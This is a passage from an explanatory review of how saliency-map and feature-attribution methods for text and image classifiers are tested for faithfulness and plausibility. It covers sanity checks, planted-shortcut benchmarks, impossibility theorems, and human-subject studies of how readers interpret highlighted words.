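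The main weakness of retraining is that the new model is not the one the map was meant to explain. Suppose a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and the original model relies only on "dreadful". If "dreadful" is deleted, a new model can learn to use "awful" and stay accurate, so a correct map gets a poor result. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy might not fall until all the redundant features are gone, so they measure it at several levels of removal. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that the test has a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps. The test also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 modified datasets and trained five models on each, which would be impractical with a large language model.

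It takes less work to train the model on damaged text beforehand. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this in its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a stated family of changes to within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered changes of that kind, such as masked text if the test masks tokens. The definition is sensible but demanding, since many generative models have been trained only on intact text.

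Other tests try to damage the input less. In one, a token with a score of 0.9 has a 0.9 probability of keeping its embedding, which is otherwise replaced with zeros. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this test favors maps with higher average scores. A map with an average score of 0.8 keeps about 80 tokens out of 100, while one with an average of 0.2 keeps about 20, so the first will seem to have found better evidence simply because more of the text remains.

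Their correction raises all the scores in a map to a common power $\alpha$, and chooses $\alpha$ so that every map keeps the same share of the text:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, $m$ is the number of tokens and $\pi$ is the share to keep. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 average 0.53. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9 and 0.5, and the average rises to 0.70.

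Huang and Chan applied the corrected test to two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Their own gradient-based method did well when the test removed important words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept those words and removed the rest. The correction makes the comparison fairer but does not really answer the original objection, because every run still contains embeddings of zeros, which correspond to no real word. The correction only randomizes which tokens are zeroed.

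### Scrambling the model

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the input. If a map shows what a model has learned, the map should change when what it learned is erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. After each step, they computed a new map and measured how similar it was to the original.

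In a second test they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a model until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They then compared its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients changed in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map no matter how much of the network Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. Such a map cannot help anyone debug the model, because it would look nearly the same if the model had learned nothing.

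Integrated gradients and gradient times input would pass a comparison of signed scores but might fail a comparison of sizes alone. The signs of the scores changed almost at once, but their sizes kept much of the original pattern. Both methods multiply by the input, so bright parts of an image tend to get large scores whatever the network has learned.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the task. Its experiments used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained models to name only one of them. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that mattered, and its maps differed visibly from those for a random model. When an image has only one object, the maps for a trained and an untrained model may both highlight it, because there is nothing else to highlight.

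Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, took a similar approach to text. They trained two classifiers, BERT and its successor ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. In one version the tokens were only full stops and commas in random order. The classifiers performed at chance level, as expected. No position or token was more useful for predicting the labels than any other, so each should have received the top score about equally often over a thousand test sequences and ten training runs.

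On ModernBERT, for instance, the plain gradient gave much higher scores to the start of the text, while integrated gradients scored full stops higher than commas. Some of this may come from the models, which can be biased even after training on noise. But the methods showed different biases on the same model, so at least some of the bias comes from the methods. A person who saw such a map of a real text could not tell that the first word was dark partly because it came first.

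Scrambling a network's weights can also show how much of a map comes from the network's design. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tests models that plan delivery routes. For one design, changing the stop with the highest saliency score altered the trained model's decision only about 1.7 times as often as it altered the decision of the same network with random weights. For other designs, the ratio was roughly 3.5 or more. Part of the first model's saliency was therefore present before training.

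Sarpong and Commey regard the two tests by Adebayo and colleagues as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program could use the model's weights as the starting point for a random-number generator and print the results as importance scores. The scores would change completely whenever the weights changed, so this useless method would pass.

### Planting the answer

All these tests lack an answer key, because nobody knows which tokens a trained model really uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, made one by teaching classifiers a rule and checking whether the maps reveal it. They invented tokens that occur nowhere else and inserted them into extra training texts, whose labels followed one of three rules:

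- **Single token.** Token A means a negative label and token B a positive one.
- **Token in context.** A and B have these meanings only if a third invented token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and the one that comes first decides the label.

The extra texts made each dataset 20% larger. Bastings and colleagues confirmed that a classifier had learned the rule by testing it on texts whose labels depended only on the invented tokens. The classifiers got at least 99.7% right, while classifiers trained without the extra texts got 50%, the same as guessing. The invented tokens must therefore have determined the answer, so a faithful map should rank them highest.

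The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, for an easy case and a hard one. The easy case is a single token in movie reviews of about 20 tokens. The hard case is a token in context in reviews about ten times as long. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads text word by word.

| Method | BERT, easy | BERT, hard | LSTM, easy | LSTM, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
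| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. Each token has a list of gradients, one for every number in its embedding, and the software must turn the list into a single score. Scoring tokens by the list's length as a vector found nearly all the planted tokens in BERT, while scoring them by the mean, which lets positive and negative values cancel, missed more than half. Some researchers had dismissed the length because it cannot show whether a token counts for or against the prediction.

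The baseline for integrated gradients mattered just as much. The table uses a mask token for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM. When Bastings and colleagues planted ordered pairs in the short reviews, integrated gradients found 71% of them in BERT with the mask token as baseline, but only 14% with the token that normally fills empty space. Integrated gradients therefore can't be called faithful or unfaithful without specifying the baseline.

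This is the most convincing automatic test because the right answer is known. But it covers only simple rules about particular words, and the results did not carry over from one network to another. Gradient times input was perfect on the LSTM's easy case but poor on BERT, so a good result on BERT is weak evidence about a current language model.

A saliency map can score perfectly on the ordered-pair test without showing that the order of A and B decides the label, because it highlights both whether the label is negative or positive. Bastings and colleagues themselves doubt that a person could easily spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlights.

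Research on large language models has begun to use planted answers as well, though the clearest recent case concerns explanations in words. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits facts inside a model, so that researchers know which explanation fits the model's actual knowledge, and then tests how often a faithfulness measure ranks that explanation first. Guessing would be right half the time. No measure did better than that on every task and model, and the most reliable one was significantly better than guessing in five cases out of eight.

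Other studies don't plant an answer. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* treats tokens as truly important if both GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked them as relevant. But these models had access only to the text, not to the computations of the model under test. Agreement with them, like agreement with human annotators, is therefore closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* sorts the errors of large language models by whether a map of the input makes the cause apparent. For a substantial share of the errors in mathematics, neither the map nor a more detailed graph of the model's internal states made the cause apparent. A deletion score would not reveal this, because a map can rank the tokens correctly without explaining an arithmetic mistake.

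### When methods disagree

In an example from Bastings and colleagues, four methods explain the same classifier's prediction for the same movie review. One method scores the token "eastwood" highest, two score it lowest, and the fourth puts it in the middle. Someone who suspected that the classifier relies on the names in a film to rate it could not tell from these scores whether it does.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They objected when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when the scores differed only in size, since each method has its own scale. One interviewee described a loan refusal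 in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures and applied them to six methods. For text, they used an LSTM that sorts news into four topics. They compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both lists.

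That figure overstates the disagreement. If two lists contain the same 11 words but one moves the last word to the top, every word changes rank and the measured agreement is zero. When order is ignored, the plain gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top-ranked words. That still leaves more than a third unshared, even though these are two of the most closely related methods.

Krishna and colleagues studied how people choose between conflicting explanations by showing 25 participants, about half of them from universities, pairs of explanations for a prediction that a defendant would reoffend. Participants who saw a disagreement could pick one explanation or neither. They picked KernelSHAP, a sampling method for Shapley values, in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation,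 such as its theory or how recently it had appeared. In another third, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition better.

Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

Measuring might not have settled the matter anyway. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, three gradient-based methods found the input whose change would alter the decision at rates within 0.02 of each other, yet they did not all rank the same kind of input as most important. Kamp and colleagues offer a tentative alternative, which is to compare the methods with each other. In their experiments, the method that differed most from the others was also the most biased. That is a reason to suspect an outlier, but not to trust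 a majority, because related methods can share a mistake.

### A proof about what the scores cannot tell

When methods disagree, choosing the one with the best mathematical properties doesn't help with some questions, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

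An invented example with one feature shows the problem. The input is 2, the baseline is 0, and there are three models:

- The output of the first rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat.
- The output of the second rises steadily and reaches 1 at an input of 2.
- The output of the third rises to 2 at an input of 1, then falls and is back at 1 when the input is 2.

In all three models, the output is 1 higher when the input is 2 than at the baseline, so every complete method must give the feature a score of 1. But a slightly larger input would leave the first model's output unchanged, raise the second's and lower the third's, so a user cannot tell from the score how the output would change.

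The theorem extends this to models with many features. For any input, any feature and any two ways the output might respond to small changes in that feature, there are two models, one for each response, in which the feature has the same score. Someone who has only the score cannot be sure of doing better than chance at telling the two models apart. So a positive score does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature.

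The theorem applies under three conditions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces, like the three above. Neural networks meet this condition, but linear models do not, and the usual methods give correct answers for linear models. Second, the baseline must lie outside the range of small changes in question, as an empty text or a black image usually does. Third, the feature must be able to take more than a few values. The numbers in an embedding can, but a token can only be present or absent, so the theorem does not directly cover deletion.

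The proof also covers only the worst case, so the networks people actually train may be easier to read than the ones in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, but none of text. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the model was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was near chance on images.

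The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. By definition, the gradient gives the right answer for small enough changes, but it fails for larger ones. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on many altered inputs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would show whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detecting a reaction. This estimate assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. Someone who only wants to know what happens without the word "bad" can remove it and run the model once more, without using a map.

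*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry nearly the same information, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful to a single model and stable across training runs with different random starts. If "dreadful" and "awful" always occur together, one run may produce a model that relies on "dreadful" and another run a model that relies on "awful". A faithful ranking must then change from one model to the other.

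The tests and theorems all deal with lists of scores. A program that deletes tokens or looks for planted ones uses the scores directly, so its result doesn't depend on whether they are ever shown as colours. Researchers need to give people a task to find out whether a reader can tell from the shading how much each word counted, or whether a developer who sees A and B highlighted would work out that their order decides the label.

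## Can people tell by looking whether a map is true to the model?

The most direct way to involve people is to show them a map and ask how well it explains the output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the answers cannot measure faithfulness, because people do not know what the model computed. If they did, they would not need the explanation. They can only compare the highlighted words with the ones they would have relied on themselves, so their answers measure plausibility.

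The argument also rules out checking maps against answer keys written by people. Annotators who mark the important words in advance know no more about the model's computation than people who rate the finished map, so their marks record how a model should reason. A method should also be able to explain wrong predictions, and when a model is wrong, there is little reason to expect its reasoning to match an annotator's.

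Jacovi and Goldberg object to relying on people's opinions of an explanation's quality, but not to every use of human participants. They list forward simulation, which compares people's predictions of the model's output with its real output, among the existing tests of faithfulness.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people which steps influenced later ones in the step-by-step text that some language models write before they answer. They checked the responses against counterfactual measurements, which show what would have happened if a step had been different. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where participants largely agreed, the majority was right only 42% of the time. The result may not carry over to saliency maps, but it suggests that agreement among raters is weak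 evidence of faithfulness.

### Four cases

Suppose two classifiers both label the review "We saw this dull film on Friday" as negative. One relies on "dull" and the other on "Friday", which happened to appear in many negative reviews during training. A map can highlight either word, and a rater sees only the review, the label and the map.

| The classifier relies on | The map highlights | Faithful | Plausible | The rater's verdict on the map |
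|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | "dull" | Yes | Yes | Good, which is right |
| "Friday" | "Friday" | Yes | No | Bad, which is wrong |
| "Friday" | "dull" | No | Yes | Good, which is wrong |
| "dull" | "Friday" | No | No | Bad, which is right |

The rater gives a map the same verdict whichever classifier it belongs to, so the verdict is right for a classifier that relies on "dull" and wrong for one that relies on "Friday". We can't tell whether to believe the rater unless we already know which word the classifier relies on.

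Asking more raters or testing more classifiers doesn't help. If 80 of 100 classifiers rely on "dull" and 20 rely on "Friday", a method that always highlights the word the classifier used gets 80 good ratings. A method that highlights the most negative word in the review, without running the classifier, gets 100. The useless method scores higher by the number of faulty classifiers, so ratings mislead most when faults are common.

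Guided backpropagation can produce sensible-looking maps of photographs even after someone has scrambled much of the network. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes two errors people can make when they judge maps by eye. They can accept a plausible picture from an edge detector that has nothing to do with the model's mechanism, or give a faithful map an unfairly low score because the model relies on something people would not, such as texture. *ExSum* (2022) holds that for some models, a correct explanation should agree poorly with human expectations.

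Nauta and colleagues report a related objection from the literature, that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" only evaluates the model's accuracy. The objection is a little too strong, because an accurate classifier can rely on "Friday" if the word is equally common in the negative test reviews.

### Whether plausibility is worth pursuing

One could accept all this and still want plausible explanations because they are easier to understand or inspire trust. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, a position paper without experiments, argue against that as well. (XAI is short for explainable AI.)

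Their first point is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's. If developers reward a method for plausibility alone, it can learn to imitate human explanations regardless of what the model did. Plausibility is still a flawed goal if they also require faithfulness, because the way to make a faithful map more plausible is to change the model to reason more like a person, which may make the model less accurate.

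Jin and colleagues also doubt that plausibility makes a model easier to understand. Their example is a model that grades brain tumours from scans. The map shows only that certain regions led to the grade. The doctor has to supply the reasoning that the region shows tumour enhancement and that enhancement indicates a high-grade tumour. This is easy if the map highlights what the doctor expected, but then the explanation comes mostly from the doctor. If the map highlights tissue outside the tumour, the model may have found a real connection that medicine doesn't yet know about, and the doctor can't supply the reasoning. Moving the highlights to where doctors would look doesn't add the missing information. Jin and colleagues would prefer explanations that also describe what the model found in the region.

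People usually take a sensible explanation as a sign of a sound conclusion. If a method makes every explanation sensible, even for wrong predictions, that sign is no longer reliable. Users will then trust the model too much, or too little if they notice the problem. Someone who accepts every prediction can do no better than the model alone, so the explanations add nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausibility "an ethical issue" on similar grounds, since people who ask for an explanation want to understand how the decision was made, not to be persuaded that it is correct.

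Jin and colleagues propose rewarding a method when its explanations are plausible for right predictions and implausible for wrong ones, so that users can treat a strange map as a warning. This goal serves users better, but meeting it doesn't show that a map is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg's invented system, whose random highlights look sensible only when the model is right, would meet it perfectly. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping faithfulness as a separate requirement.

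### Looking for defects in a model

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether strange maps do work as a warning. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, each with the model's predicted breed and a saliency map. They then rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

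One model was sound and the other conditions each had a defect:

- **Random labels.** The researchers had shuffled the breeds in the training data.
- **Scrambled layer.** Random numbers had replaced the learned weights of the last layer.
- **Unfamiliar dogs.** The photographs showed breeds that the model had never learned.
- **Background shortcut.** In training, each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a waterfall for Saint Bernards, so the model could learn the backgrounds instead of the dogs.

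Participants firmly rejected the first three, usually saying that the predicted breeds were wrong, which they could tell without a map. The background shortcut is more informative. Its test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so the predicted breeds were presumably mostly right and the map was the main clue. Most participants said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet they rejected this model less clearly than the others.

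The average ratings also depended on which method produced the map. One of the methods, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image.

| Method | Sound model | Background shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied primarily on the predicted labels. The ratings suggest that the maps had some influence too, because participants rated the sound model about a point lower when integrated gradients explained it, although its predictions were the same. They rated the shortcut model well below the sound one with two of the methods, but slightly above it with integrated gradients. The study had no group without maps, so we can't tell how much any method helped. The researchers also point out that participants knew about dogs and might have used the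 maps differently in a field where they couldn't check the labels themselves.

A second experiment added the missing control group. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) had 200 people rate dog classifiers on the same scale. About half of them had trained a model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues, which are features that go with the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it, and told the other group nothing.

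Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and others saw concept scores, which measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept named in advance. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Model with spurious cue, no warning | Model with spurious cue, warning |
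|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, the maps lowered the median rating of the defective model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. This suggests some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. Warning people who had maps did not change the median. Only a warning combined with concept scores lowered the median to 2, and concept scores have the advantage that someone has already thought of the cue and named it.

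The computed part of the 2022 study shows that the participants' hesitation was partly justified. The researchers trained models to estimate a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, and added a cue, such as a hospital tag or a blurred background, to the images in one class. They scored each map on its image similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the cue, treating 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and 0.2 to 0.4 as weak.

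With the plain gradient, the maps scored 0.65 for models that relied on the tag and 0.56 for models that ignored it, so someone who saw a highlighted tag could not safely conclude that the model used it. For models that relied on the blur, which is less visible, the score was only 0.21, so the maps could miss a cue that the model did use.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues effectively. Like the computed part of the 2022 study, it compares explanations of models that have learned a cue with explanations of models that haven't. If the two sets differ, the explanations contain some trace of the cue. But a tester who has only the defective model has nothing to compare its maps with, and might not recognise the trace.

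### Overlap with human annotations

Many researchers save the cost of new raters by comparing maps with annotations that people made beforehand. A common score is intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap S|}{|H \cup S|}$$

Here $H$ is the set of words that people marked and $S$ is the set that the map highlights. The score is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If people marked only "dull" and the map highlights "dull" and "film", the score is 1/2. In the Pointing Game, another common score, a map gets 1 if its highest-ranked part lies within the human annotation and 0 otherwise. The same map gets 1 if it ranks "dull" above "film".

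Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, had ten online workers annotate each of 1,100 images and 400 texts. For movie reviews, the workers marked the words and phrases that explained the positive or negative sentiment. Words marked by more workers got more weight, so a map can score better by ranking the marked words in order of weight. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, also uses the degree of agreement among annotators in this way, and reports overlap with the annotations as plausibility, separately from faithfulness.

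The annotation task involved no model, and Mohseni and colleagues state that their benchmark is not meant to measure whether a map is faithful to one. Scoring maps by their overlap with the annotations therefore leads to the same errors the rater makes in the four cases.

Scores from human annotations aren't a perfect substitute for raters. Mohseni and colleagues asked 200 people to rate maps of cat and dog photographs from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with the scores from human annotations, and at only 0.27 with scores from plain outlines of the animals. Appearance also affected the ratings. Participants rated LIME's blocky maps differently from the smooth maps of Grad-CAM, a method for image classifiers, and the annotation scores did not explain the difference.

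They were also harsher on maps that missed part of the animal than on maps that included some background. Jin and colleagues found the reverse among neurosurgeons, who preferred a map that missed part of what they considered important to one that highlighted something unexpected. The tasks differed, but raters evidently do not share one standard of plausibility.

### Using a faithful map to judge the model

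Human judgment is easier to defend if the map has already been shown to be faithful by other means. Only the first two of the four cases then remain. If the map highlights "dull", the classifier relies on "dull", and if it highlights "Friday", the classifier is faulty. The rater's reaction to the map is then a judgment of the classifier, and it is right both times. *VisFIS* (2022) states that agreement between a model's explanations and human ones is evidence that the model reasons like a person only if the explanations are faithful.

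In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024) used overlap scores this way, to find faults in models. They added a small coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. They trained one model on images where the colour matched the digit, with red for 0, orange for 1 and so on, and another on images where the colour was random. Both models were more than 98% accurate on test images with matching colours. When the colours no longer matched, the accuracy of the model trained on matching colours fell to 46%.

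The maps showed the difference without that second test. For the sound model, the most important pixel was on the digit in 70% of the images. For the other model, it was on the digit in 5% and in the coloured square in 94%. A reader could see this problem without suspecting the square beforehand, knowing only that a model should recognise a digit from the digit itself.

Bang and colleagues repeated the test with models that detect smiles. In the training photographs for one model, people with black hair were usually smiling and people with blond hair usually weren't. That model's most important pixel was never in the mouth region, compared with 26% of the time for a model trained on balanced photographs.

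The second figure is low for a sound model, partly because the annotation was too narrow, since people also smile with their cheeks and eyes. When Bang and colleagues trained three models on the balanced photographs, all were 92% to 93% accurate, but the most important pixel lay in the mouth region 84% of the time for one model and less than 1% for another, which focused more on the nose. A low overlap is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault. A high overlap can also hide a fault. For example, a model that recognises apples only by their red colour would highlight the apple, as an annotator would.

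Establishing faithfulness first is difficult. Bang and colleagues built the shortcut themselves and could confirm it by changing the colours, but the 2022 X-ray maps highlighted tags that the model did not use. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the test has to fit the question, such as whether the prediction changes when the cue is removed.

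*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studied explanation-guided learning, which uses explanations to steer a model's training, on models with known shortcuts. Across six explanation methods, models that behaved better did not necessarily have more plausible or more faithful maps, and models with more plausible maps did not necessarily rely less on the shortcut. A developer who trained a model until its maps looked right could therefore end up with a model that still relied on the shortcut, with no visible sign of it.

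It is safer to treat an odd-looking map as a reason to test the model. If "Friday" is highlighted, replacing it with "Monday" in many reviews will show whether the classifier uses the word, but not whether it should. Similarly, the program that finds a model's dependence on a hospital tag cannot determine that the tag is irrelevant to a child's bones. Adebayo and colleagues write in the 2022 study that deciding whether a cue is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise.

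## Do readers see in highlighted words what the map says?

A person who checks a classifier with a faithful map still has to read the map correctly. If "Friday" has a high score but readers think the word hardly mattered, they will miss the fault. In experiments with lay readers, colour had by far the strongest influence on how important a word seemed, but features unrelated to the score, such as word length, also had an effect.

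### Rating words with random scores

Schuff and colleagues recruited 50 people through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant saw 150 short sentences from customer reviews, in random order, and a red background behind each word showed its score for a model that judges sentiment. For each sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought one word was to the model, such as "Don" in "Great Service, Thanks Don". The researchers analysed 7,442 of the 7,500 ratings, after removing those for very long words and those given very slowly.

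The scores were random, and each participant saw different ones for the same sentence, so the maps covered the whole range of colours, including nonsensical patterns, which a real model can also produce. Random scores also separate a word's colour from its meaning. With a real sentiment model, "horrible" would usually be dark red, so a high rating could come from the colour or from the reader's own opinion of the word. With random scores, "horrible" is as likely to be pale as dark. If readers still rate it higher than neutral words of the same colour, the colour can't explain the difference.

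Nobody can say which rating a particular shade of red deserves, so Schuff and colleagues could not simply count errors. They fitted a statistical model that estimates whether words of the same colour get different ratings when they differ in some other way. It treats perceived importance as a continuous quantity, made up mainly of separate contributions:

$$\text{perceived importance} = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + \text{participant}$$

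Each $f$ is a curve fitted to the data, so a contribution can rise and then fall. The last term allows for people who give high ratings to everything. The model also estimates the thresholds at which a rating changes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on. In this experiment, these thresholds were about two units apart, so a factor had to add about two units to raise a rating by a full point.

### What shifted the ratings

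The curve for colour covered by far the widest range, so participants mostly read the maps as intended. But five other factors also had significant effects. If readers had considered only the colour, all the other curves would have been flat.

Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. They were lower in longer sentences and drifted upwards during the experiment. Strongly positive or negative words seemed more important than words with little sentiment. A word of unchanged colour received a lower rating when more of the other words in its sentence were darker. Participants also differed in how closely their ratings followed the colour, so two people can draw different conclusions from the same map.

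Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with 25 participants, who rated words for a fact-checking model. Word length, sentence length and position in the experiment affected the ratings again, and this time so did capital letters, grammatical role and the word's place in the sentence.

In the German results, words written entirely in capitals scored 1.91 units higher than lower-case words. The thresholds were about 1.7 units apart, so this is slightly more than one rating point, though the estimate is imprecise. A capital first letter added 0.41 units, or about a quarter of a point. Expressions of time, such as "today", scored about a full point above punctuation marks. Schuff and colleagues suggest that grammar had more influence here because dates and numbers matter more for checking a fact than for judging sentiment.

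A third study used real scores, computed with integrated gradients for an English sentiment classifier. It had 60 new participants and 150 new review sentences. Word length and the colours of the other words mattered again, and so did how common a word is. The effects of sentence length, sentiment and position in the experiment were not significant. Participants saw the ordinary coloured map for only a third of the sentences. That left about 3,000 ratings, so this study was less likely to detect small effects.

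In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) then tried the task on 150 English sentences from Wikipedia, again with a supposed fact-checking model. They analysed the ratings of 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores from a real model. The table shows which factors had a significant effect in each of the five experiments, after allowing for colour.

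| Factor | Reviews, random scores | German, random scores | Reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random scores | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Position in the experiment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rank of the word's colour in the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
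| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| How common the word is | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Place in the sentence | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sentiment | Yes | Not tested | No | Not tested | Not tested |

Only word length had an effect every time. Jacovi and colleagues write that the effect of capital letters recurred with both random and SHAP scores, but it was not significant in their detailed statistics for SHAP (p = 0.71). Most of the other effects seem to depend on the text, the task or the scores, so they may not occur in, say, a display for legal contracts.

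### Three possible causes

Schuff and colleagues propose that readers project their own reasoning onto the model. This would explain why words with strong sentiment received higher ratings regardless of their colour. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because they could not see why a full stop would be important, "even though the AI coded it as red color".

That participant had seen the colour but trusted their own judgement over it. The ratings therefore reflect both misreading the map and disbelieving it. Either way, the reader gets a different idea of the model than the scores were supposed to convey.

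Knowing about AI may not stop people from inferring human-like mental abilities from its explanations. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022), computer-science students who had studied AI made this inference, as did people without that background. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the explanation gave no explicit justification for the decision.

Another proposed cause is visual perception. A longer word has a larger coloured background, which may make it look more important. In *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding*, Alexander, Chang and colleagues report a related bias, in which irrelevant features such as a word's length can influence comparisons of font size, though less than people usually assume. But the size of the coloured area does not explain why ratings in the first experiment fell again beyond eight characters.

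Colours also lack a fixed reference point, so readers compare the words with one another. One participant counted four shades in "Absolutely amazing job!" and gave "Absolutely" a 3 because it seemed to be the third darkest. Schuff and colleagues explain the effect of sentence length similarly. A long sentence shows more colours, so readers may expect a wider range and hold back their highest ratings. Some participants also treated a very pale background as no colour and chose 1, although the scores contain no such distinction.

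Finally, readers may learn during the experiment. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants gave cautious ratings at first, to leave room for more extreme examples, and became less cautious once they knew the range. In the English experiment, ratings were still rising after 150 sentences, while in the German one they levelled off about halfway through. The researchers gave no practice examples because they wanted to observe this effect. Someone who audits a model by looking at a few maps might therefore rate the same colours differently after seeing a hundred.

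### The colours of neighbouring words

Jacovi and colleagues ran their experiments mainly to test whether the colour of one word affects how people read the word next to it. In "headquartered in New York since its IPO", for example, the map has separate scores for "New" and "York", but people read the two words as one name.

The researchers compared left neighbours with right neighbours, and neighbours in the same phrase with neighbours outside it. Two words counted as a phrase if they formed a grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often in Wikipedia, as "ice hockey" does. Changing the exact definition made little difference to the results.

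With random scores, a word's rating moved towards the colour of its left neighbour if both words belonged to the same phrase and the rated word was moderately coloured. A dark "New" would make "York" seem more important. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a dark "since" would make "York" seem less important. Psychologists call these effects assimilation and contrast. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that readers take in a phrase as a whole but compare unrelated words one by one.

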